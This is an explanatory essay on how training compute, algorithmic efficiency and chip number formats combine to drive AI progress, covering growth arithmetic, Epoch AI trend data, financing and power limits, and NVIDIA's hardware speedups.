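# Do compute, algorithmic efficiency and hardware precision compound to drive AI progress?

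## The three trends and what it means for them to compound

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and a common explanation is that several trends have each grown exponentially. Computers perform more operations for the same money, researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result, and machines, from chip-making tools to robots, work more precisely. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. People who give this explanation often add that the trends "compound". When applied to several trends at once, the word has at least three meanings, which lead to quite different expectations about how fast AI will improve.

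### Where the explanation comes from

The oldest part of this question concerns hardware. In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. His student Hans Moravec, who was trying to make robots see, thought the machines were far too slow, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

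Moravec (1998) based a forecast on this conviction in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

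As evidence that hardware had been holding AI back, Moravec pointed to the years from 1960 to 1990. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers used the gain to get cheaper machines for more people, and their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognize speech. This is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of hardware, because by Moravec's own account the faster machines also favored programs that learn from examples over hand-written ones, so the algorithms were changing too. The economist Robin Hanson raised another difficulty in their published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked whether the pace of AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. If it depends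 on the typical one, he argued, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed AI up.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) extended the argument to technology in general. He argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress accelerates. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

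Gill Pratt had run a contest for disaster-response robots at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, suggested that robots might soon diversify as abruptly as animal life did half a billion years ago. Schmoller (2015), in *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's robotics challenge looks ahead*, lists Pratt's eight technical drivers. Five are exponential: computing performance, wireless communication, the Internet, data storage and the world's total computing power. Tools for designing and manufacturing electromechanical parts, energy storage, and the power efficiency of electronics are listed only as "improvements". To these drivers Pratt added two newer techniques, deep learning and "cloud robotics", in which every robot learns from the experience of all the others. Together they could set off a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth".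 He would not say when; Discover's *What a Robot Cambrian Explosion Means* quotes his remark that the timing of tipping points is hard to predict. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has also attributed progress in robotics to a list of exponential trends.

The technologies on Pratt's list have improved at more uneven rates than the slogan "exponential technologies" suggests. Ghaffarzadeh (2018), in *Robotic Revolution*, reported that the cost of computing had fallen about a trillionfold since about 1940, halving roughly every two years. The energy that a kilogram of lithium-ion battery holds only tripled between 1991 and 2011, a doubling time of more than twelve years, because chemistry limits it. Pratt's list includes mechanical precision only through manufacturing tools, and he doesn't claim that it grows exponentially. More recently, the Toyota Research Institute, which Pratt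 now heads, summarized his views in *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, saying that humanoid robots have advanced because of their AI "brains" and that reasoning and data remain obstacles.

### What the trends measure

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Hanson's question doesn't arise with this measure, because it counts the operations used to train one model, regardless of who owned the machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. How much training compute a developer can afford depends on its budget and on *price-performance*, the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys.

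*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. It rises with better algorithms, data and training methods. The *efficiency gain* of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), efficiency triples every year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. One can also hold training compute fixed and measure how much more capable the models become. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both approaches. Fixing capability gives a factor that can be multiplied with compute, while fixing compute gives a number of points on a capability scale.

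*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance without any new algorithms. It estimates growth of more than tenfold a year, counting only the initial training on general data.

"Precision" has two meanings, and neither fits neatly beside compute as a third factor. *Arithmetic precision* is the number of bits a computer uses to store and multiply each number. Designers have deliberately reduced it in AI chips because shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, which lets the chip perform more operations per second. *Mechanical precision* is how closely a machine's position or a part's shape matches what its designers intended, and it has been improving. Lower arithmetic precision makes chips faster,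 and finer manufacturing makes transistors smaller. Both effects are already included in price-performance, and hence in training compute, so multiplying them in again would count them twice. The mechanical precision of a robot's joints and grippers is a separate factor because it affects what the robot can do with whatever intelligence it has.

### Three meanings of "compound"

The most modest claim is that each trend grows exponentially by itself. If it does, it forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply the value by the same amount. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), it has held for more than half a century. A long record is necessary because a trend that will eventually level off looks exponential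 in its early years. Kurzweil accepted that each method of making computers levels off in this way, but his argument assumed that a new one would take over each time.

A stronger claim is that the trends multiply at a given moment, so that a threefold gain in algorithms on a computer ten times as fast gives a thirtyfold gain overall. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to one of Kurzweil's books, treats this as the general rule, with better circuit designs and faster algorithms each multiplying computing speed. Researchers can test the claim for AI by training models with an old method and a new one, first with little compute and then with a lot, and measuring how much compute the new method saves. If it saves a factor of three at both scales, compute and algorithms multiply. If it saves a factor of three at the small scale and ten at the large one,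 it is a *scale-dependent improvement*, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress appears only with more compute. There may also be a bottleneck, where improving one thing achieves nothing until another improves. For example, a faster processor will not help a robot whose gripper drops the part. Graphs of effective compute cannot distinguish between these cases, because they are made by multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency.

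The boldest claim, which Pratt's "virtuous cycle" depends on, is that there is feedback between the trends, so that a higher *level* of one raises the *growth rate* of another. Faster chips might let researchers try more ideas and so find better algorithms sooner, or AI might help to design its own successors. Testing this claim requires evidence that algorithms improve at a faster rate when compute becomes more plentiful, while the number of researchers and their funding stay about the same. That evidence is much harder to find than two curves rising together, which wouldn't be enough because more investment would raise both.

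### The arithmetic of combined growth

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory's training compute grows fourfold every year and its algorithmic efficiency doubles. If these gains multiply, its effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 2 = 8 each year.

| | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor over three years | Doublings over three years | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 | 6 months | 64 | 6 | 67% |
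| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 | 12 months | 8 | 3 | 33% |
| Effective compute | 8 | 4 months | 512 | 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the factors (64 × 8 = 512) is equivalent to adding the doublings (6 + 3 = 9), because a count of doublings is a base-2 logarithm. Logarithms to any base add in this way, which is why one computes shares of growth from them. Compute supplied six of the nine doublings, or two-thirds, and its share would be the same after one year or ten. Comparing the raw factors, 64 and 8, would give compute 89 percent after three years and a larger share later, even though the laboratory's growth rates had not changed.

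A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year doubles every log 2 / log *g* years. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to an annual factor of 2^(12/*d*), so a doubling time of eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year.

Real figures work the same way. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of training compute at roughly 10,000 times and the gain from algorithms at about 80. In powers of ten that is 4 and 1.9, so compute accounts for 68 percent of the growth in effective compute, close to its share in the invented laboratory. (Whether capability grows in step with effective compute is a separate matter.)

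Logarithmic shares can mislead if read as ordinary percentages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations: the switch to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If the total gain were a factor of 1,000, those two would contribute a factor of about 440 and everything else a factor of 2.3. Both innovations also depend on scale, so they would have been worth much less if compute had not grown. Dividing the gains into shares therefore assumes a separation between compute and algorithms that does not entirely hold here.

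### When growth accelerates

In the invented laboratory, effective compute after *t* years is 4ᵗ × 2ᵗ = 8ᵗ times what it was at the start. This exponential is faster than either of its parts, but its doubling time stays fixed at four months. Multiplying any number of trends that grow at constant rates adds their growth rates, and the sum is also constant. If "acceleration" means that the growth rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink, multiplication does not produce it.

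Feedback between the trends can make growth accelerate. Suppose that growing compute helps the laboratory's researchers, so that algorithmic efficiency doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third. Effective compute then grows 8-fold, 12-fold and 16-fold in those years. After three years it has grown 1,536-fold, compared with 512-fold if efficiency had only doubled each year, and its doubling time has fallen from four months to three.

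Feedback does not always increase the growth rate. Kurzweil's appendix begins with a model in which knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed. This gives d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, where *k* is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. A steady exponential trend may therefore already include feedback.

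How the growth rate changes depends on the strength of the feedback, which we can vary by replacing *W* with *Wᵃ*. If the exponent *a* is below 1, each advance makes the next one relatively harder, and the growth rate falls over time. If *a* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and *W* reaches infinity at a finite date. With *a* = 2, and with *k* and the starting level both set to 1, *W* doubles after half a year, again after another quarter and again after another eighth, and reaches infinity at the end of the first year. No physical process does that, and Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

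Kurzweil settled on something in between, a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He got it by adding exponentially growing resources for computing to the simple loop. The result fits the upward bend in his twentieth-century data, but the bend is ambiguous, because rising spending on computers would produce one even if the computers gave their designers no additional help. Our World in Data reports a trend without a bend, in which the capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. That constant doubling time means growth was exponential but did not accelerate, though the two series need not agree, because Kurzweil was measuring speed per dollar.

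## How training compute grows, and what could slow it

The total compute used in a training run, in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. That share, called utilization, is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, gives an idea of the numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 60,000 chips, 120 days (10.4 million seconds) and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the total is

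60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 10.4 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At the typical rental price of $2 per chip per hour, such a run costs about $350 million. Using the low ends of both ranges would halve the compute, and using the high ends would more than double it. Epoch AI's largest listed estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch AI also fitted a separate trend to each factor for leading models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Utilization may also have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models had usable figures.

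### How much of the growth is spending

The same growth can also be divided into spending and price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the current rates. A model counts as "frontier" here if it was among the five that had used the most compute when it came out.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Measured since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 2020 |
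| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | not stated |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 2024 |

If spending grows 3.5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, training compute should grow 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times a year, which agrees with the measured rate. Spending's share of the growth is log 3.5 / (log 3.5 + log 1.49) = 0.544 / 0.717, or 76 percent. Bigger budgets add about 1.8 doublings a year, and better chips add about 0.6.

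The periods in the table differ, so the close match is partly luck. Price-performance was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a growth rate measured since 2023 is sensitive to the end date. Epoch's earlier estimate that price-performance grew 1.35 times a year would raise spending's share to 81 percent and put predicted compute growth at 4.7 times a year, still within the measured rate's 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times. The cost trend is also uncertain. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found growth of only 2.4 times a year since 2016, using a cost model that included staff and energy.

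These choices do not change the conclusion that spending drives most of the growth. In the breakdown since 2018, nearly three-quarters of the growth in training compute came from more chips and longer runs, both of which a developer has to pay for. Computing speed per dollar, the trend that Kurzweil plotted, explains only about a quarter of the recent growth. Most of the rest reflects investors' willingness to pay, which has no equivalent of Moore's law.

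### How long a run can last

The nearest limit on the growth of training compute is the length of a training run. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that a run of more than about nine months is a mistake, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer that starts later can use better ones.

Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run must keep the chips and methods it started with. Epoch assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and price-performance rises 1.35 times, so waiting a year makes each day of training 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive. For a run that lasts *d* years, effective compute at the deadline is then proportional to

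*d* × 4.05⁻ᵈ.

A longer run increases the first factor but requires an earlier start, which reduces the second. The product is largest when *d* = 1 / ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years. This is 8.6 months, Epoch's central estimate, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If current trends continue, frontier runs would reach the ceiling around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

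Faster algorithmic progress can reduce the compute worth putting into a single training run, because it shortens the optimal run. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the optimal run would last under six months. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5 / 1.4), unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

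### Why training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips

Every training run draws on the world's stock of AI chips, so its compute is also the product of

world computing power × the laboratory's share of it × the run's share of the laboratory's computing power × the length of the run.

Neither share can exceed 100 percent, and economics limits how long a training run can last. Once both shares and the length of the run stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the world's computing power.

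The leading laboratories have not yet reached that point. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they were using a little under 40% of the computing power that was running. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

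These shares have been rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Three other large laboratories are competing for the same chips, so the two companies could not keep outgrowing the world total for that long.

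A laboratory can also enlarge its biggest training run faster than its stock of chips grows, for a while, by diverting chips from other work. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. A run like the one worked out above would account for only 7 percent of that, and most of the rest probably went on experiments. Diverting chips to the biggest run would leave fewer for the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms.

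A rough calculation shows what the ceilings would cost. World computing power tripling, a laboratory's share growing by 4/3 and runs lengthening 1.4 times would together give growth of 3 × 4/3 × 1.4 = 5.6 times a year, not far from the fivefold trend. If runs stop lengthening, that drops to 4 times, and if the laboratory's share stops rising as well, it drops to 3. (This leaves out any change in the run's share of the laboratory's chips, and the rates come from different periods.)

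Even 3 may be too high, because the stock of chips eventually grows at the rate of sales, and sales measured in computing power are growing 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Demand still exceeds supply, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

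### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, pay for much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI found that their capital spending has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown only 23 percent a year. If both trends continue, their combined spending will exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026, and they will have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new shares. Oracle's spending had already exceeded its operating cash by early 2026, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

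So far investors have supplied the difference. By June 2026, the five had raised $255 billion that year, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

Laboratories with modest revenue have also been able to borrow. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders committed to it, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for TPUs that Anthropic leases. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders demanded 8.5 percent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and is repaid last, compared with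 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. These loans show that lenders will provide tens of billions of dollars when a larger company takes on part of the risk, but they are weaker evidence that lenders would provide trillions, because the guarantors' own credit is limited.

The trend would soon require trillions of dollars a year. Suppose the laboratories can no longer increase their share and want computing power to keep growing 4 times a year. If price-performance rises 1.49 times a year, spending must grow 4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of today's annual world output.

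The analyst consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that hyperscalers' capital spending will rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay nearly flat until 2030. If spending did flatten, the computing power that these companies buy each year would grow only as fast as price-performance improves. But forecasts so far ahead deserve little weight when spending has nearly doubled in a single year.

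### Electric power and construction time

OpenAI's data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is enough for nearly a million American homes. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little more slowly than before.

Power capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates amount to growth of 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 1.4 times a year. But these gains only delay the problem of supplying enough power.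 In a study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, at least twice what all of OpenAI's data centers could draw at the end of 2025.

A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that it costs $38 billion up front. The building time excludes earlier planning, because Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to measure it from the first visible clearing of land.

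The most detailed argument for an early slowdown is based on long building times. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI pointed out that the delay between planning a project and using it grows with the project's size. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about six months. An ordinary large data center takes one or two years, a very large one with its own power plant two or three, and a new chip factory four or five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year. Investors would rather see returns from one step before paying for the next, so they have to wait longer each time. If the 2025 trend had continued, one laboratory would have owned a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030. Accounting for these delays, the analysis moved the date to about 2035.

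The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's budget. The analysis started from a stock of computing that was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Data centers can also be built faster than is typical. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

The evidence from sites under construction is more mixed. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. The largest that Epoch AI expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. At that rate, the computing power of the largest data center would double about every eleven months, compared with every seven until now. Most of what will open by then is already being built, but plans change. On the same list, Colossus 2 was expected to reach only 1.1 million in July 2026.

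### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Training compute grows less evenly from model to model than a smooth growth rate implies. Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the first pass over general data, as for *post-training*, which is everything that follows. Around September 2024, they found ways to make much better use of post-training, chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods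 gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the spare computing power for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Epoch analyst Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have been a strong reason not to build on it.

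GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but this is poor evidence that compute had stopped mattering. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall. Developers also could not repeat the saving for long. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and any further increase would then enlarge the whole budget. For this reason, Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

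The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which are not always those of the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. Public data on the leading companies' models have also been sparse since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain. Training compute has also become harder to define, because a large model may generate the data used to train a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

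Running finished models for users, called inference, uses chips that could otherwise train new models. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, about a quarter of its compute budget, and the share rose to about half in 2025. That leaves a smaller share for training, but inference also brings in revenue to pay for more chips.

### Whether the growth can last until 2030

Epoch AI has argued both that scaling will continue and that it will slow. In 2024 it examined four possible limits: electric power, chip production, the supply of data, and the unavoidable delays as signals pass through a model and between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise judges that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably keep growing exponentially until then. In its view, the most likely causes of a departure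 from the trend are a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which could speed up growth.

This optimistic case is compatible with a slowdown. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times as large as that of Grok 4, released in July 2025. Reaching that size during 2030 requires the largest run to grow by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. At a factor of 5 a year, it would pass that size in the first half of 2029.

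By May 2026, Epoch was arguing that within a few years either the laboratories' computing power would grow more slowly or the laboratories would come to dominate the industry, and possibly both. It did not expect progress to stop, because even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving.

The two cases differ mainly in the years after 2027. Until then, growth of around 4 times a year looks well supported, because developers have already ordered the chips, borrowed the money and broken ground on the sites. After that, laboratories will have much less room to lengthen runs and take a larger share of the world's chips, so growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year seems more likely, or less if spending levels off. Keeping the old pace would require budgets that Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. In that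 case, more capable AI would generate the money for more compute, which is the kind of feedback that Pratt's "virtuous cycle" requires.

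## What makes AI chips faster: smaller transistors, fewer bits and specialised circuits

Faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, attributes the largest part of the speedup to using numbers with fewer bits, and a small part to shrinking transistors, the explanation Moore's law would suggest.

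### Dividing up a thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares NVIDIA's K20X chip of 2012, which performs 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs up to 4,000 trillion. It divides this thousandfold gain into four factors, whose product is exactly 1,000. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations per second, and puts the gain at 5,000 times, though the factors it gives for that period multiply to 4,800.

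| Source of the gain | Ten years to 2023 | Share of growth | Twelve years to 2024 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can do arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which in Dally's figures takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third, which counts as two operations, takes 1.5. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced circuits called tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, the main computation in a neural network. One tensor core instruction performs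 128 operations, using the same 30 picojoules of overhead and 110 for the arithmetic. The energy per operation falls from 31.5 / 2 ≈ 15.8 picojoules to 140 / 128 ≈ 1.1, a factor of about 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, end up near zero. If a developer sets two of every four weights to exactly zero and retrains the rest, NVIDIA's chips since 2020 can skip half the multiplications. The factor of 2 applies only to models prepared this way.

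From the "28 nanometers" manufacturing process to the "4 nanometers" one, the range in the comparison, the spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank by less than a factor of three. Dally thinks this spacing matters most. In a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he called such process names, which imply a sevenfold shrink here, "a little bit made up".

NVIDIA promotes this trend as "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the company's account of the 2023 talk, specifies that the thousandfold gain is for inference. The figures are NVIDIA's own and give peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. They also compare 32-bit operations on the oldest chip with 8-bit or 4-bit operations on the newest.

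### The gain at a fixed number format

Epoch AI lists the speeds of many chips separately for each number format, so the same gain can be broken down in a different way. The table below goes from the K20X to the H100 in steps, changing one thing at a time where the data allow. TF32 is a lower-precision version of the 32-bit format.

| Chip and type of operation | Trillion operations per second | Factor gained | Share of growth |
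|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, ordinary circuits, 32-bit | 3.9 | – | – |
| H100, ordinary circuits, 32-bit | 67 | 17× | 41% |
| H100, tensor cores, TF32 | 490 | 7.3× | 29% |
| H100, tensor cores, 8-bit | 2,000 | 4.1× | 20% |
| H100, tensor cores, 8-bit, with sparsity | 4,000 | 2× | 10% |

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became 17 times as fast without tensor cores or shorter numbers. Smaller transistors, bigger chips, better designs and higher power consumption all contributed. Dally's figure for the manufacturing process is much lower, at 2.5, because he measured it as performance per watt. He also credited each halving of the bits with a fourfold gain, based on the energy saved in multiplication, although it usually only doubles a chip's speed. The factors in both breakdowns multiply to about 1,000. The claim that smaller transistors hardly mattered therefore depends on judging chips by energy rather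 than speed.

Epoch AI found that, across all manufacturers in its data, tensor cores and shorter formats together account for about half the improvement since their introduction. That agrees with the 49 percent they contribute in the table.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025, leaving sparsity out of their main figures. Speed grew 62 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 51 percent in 32-bit, compared with about 100 percent in Dally's series. They consider Huang's law inflated by nearly a factor of two because it mixes formats. Their own series also mix formats somewhat. The 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, and the 32-bit series switches to TF32 in 2020.

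At 51 percent a year, speed grows 63-fold in a decade. Dividing Dally's 1,000-fold gain by the factor of 16 he attributes to number formats gives 62.5. The two accounts are compatible, but their periods and definitions differ too much for one to confirm the other.

Specialized circuits take up space that other circuits could use. NVIDIA's best chips got faster at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, until the H100 in 2022, and then got slower. By 2025, AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic. Some of the apparent progress in AI chips comes from shifting resources to AI from other uses.

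Memory has also lagged behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which NVIDIA's top chips can read from memory, called bandwidth, grew 30 percent a year, or about 13-fold in a decade. A language model writing text has to read all its weights again for each new token (a word or part of a word), unless the chip serves many users at once. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one, so a chip could read about 13 × 4 = 52 times as many weights per second as ten years earlier. For a single user, that is a better guide to the improvement in inference than 1,000.

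### What a number's bits do

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits choose a power of two, and the fraction bits give the digits that multiply it, so 6 becomes 1.5 × 2². The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits (IEEE Spectrum, republished by StatNano, 2023). The exponent bits set the range of sizes a format can express, and the fraction bits set how finely it divides that range. The 16-bit format BF16, which AI developers often use, keeps all 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits.

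Using fewer bits saves the most energy and circuit area in multiplication. As in long multiplication by hand, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. In figures that Dally cites for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, 15.5 times the 0.2 picojoules needed for two 8-bit integers. The 8-bit circuit is also about a twelfth of the size. For addition, energy and area fall only about in proportion to the number of bits.

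The energy needed to move a number falls in proportion to the number of bits used to store it. This saving matters a great deal because moving numbers takes so much energy. Reading 32 bits from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Using fewer bits increases rounding error. BF16 can represent most numbers to within 0.4 percent, and an 8-bit format with three fraction bits to within about 6 percent. The usual 4-bit format has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A value between 1 and 6 can be off by up to 20 percent. The narrow range is an even bigger problem, because the largest magnitude is only 12 times the smallest one above zero.

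### How block scaling makes 4 bits usable

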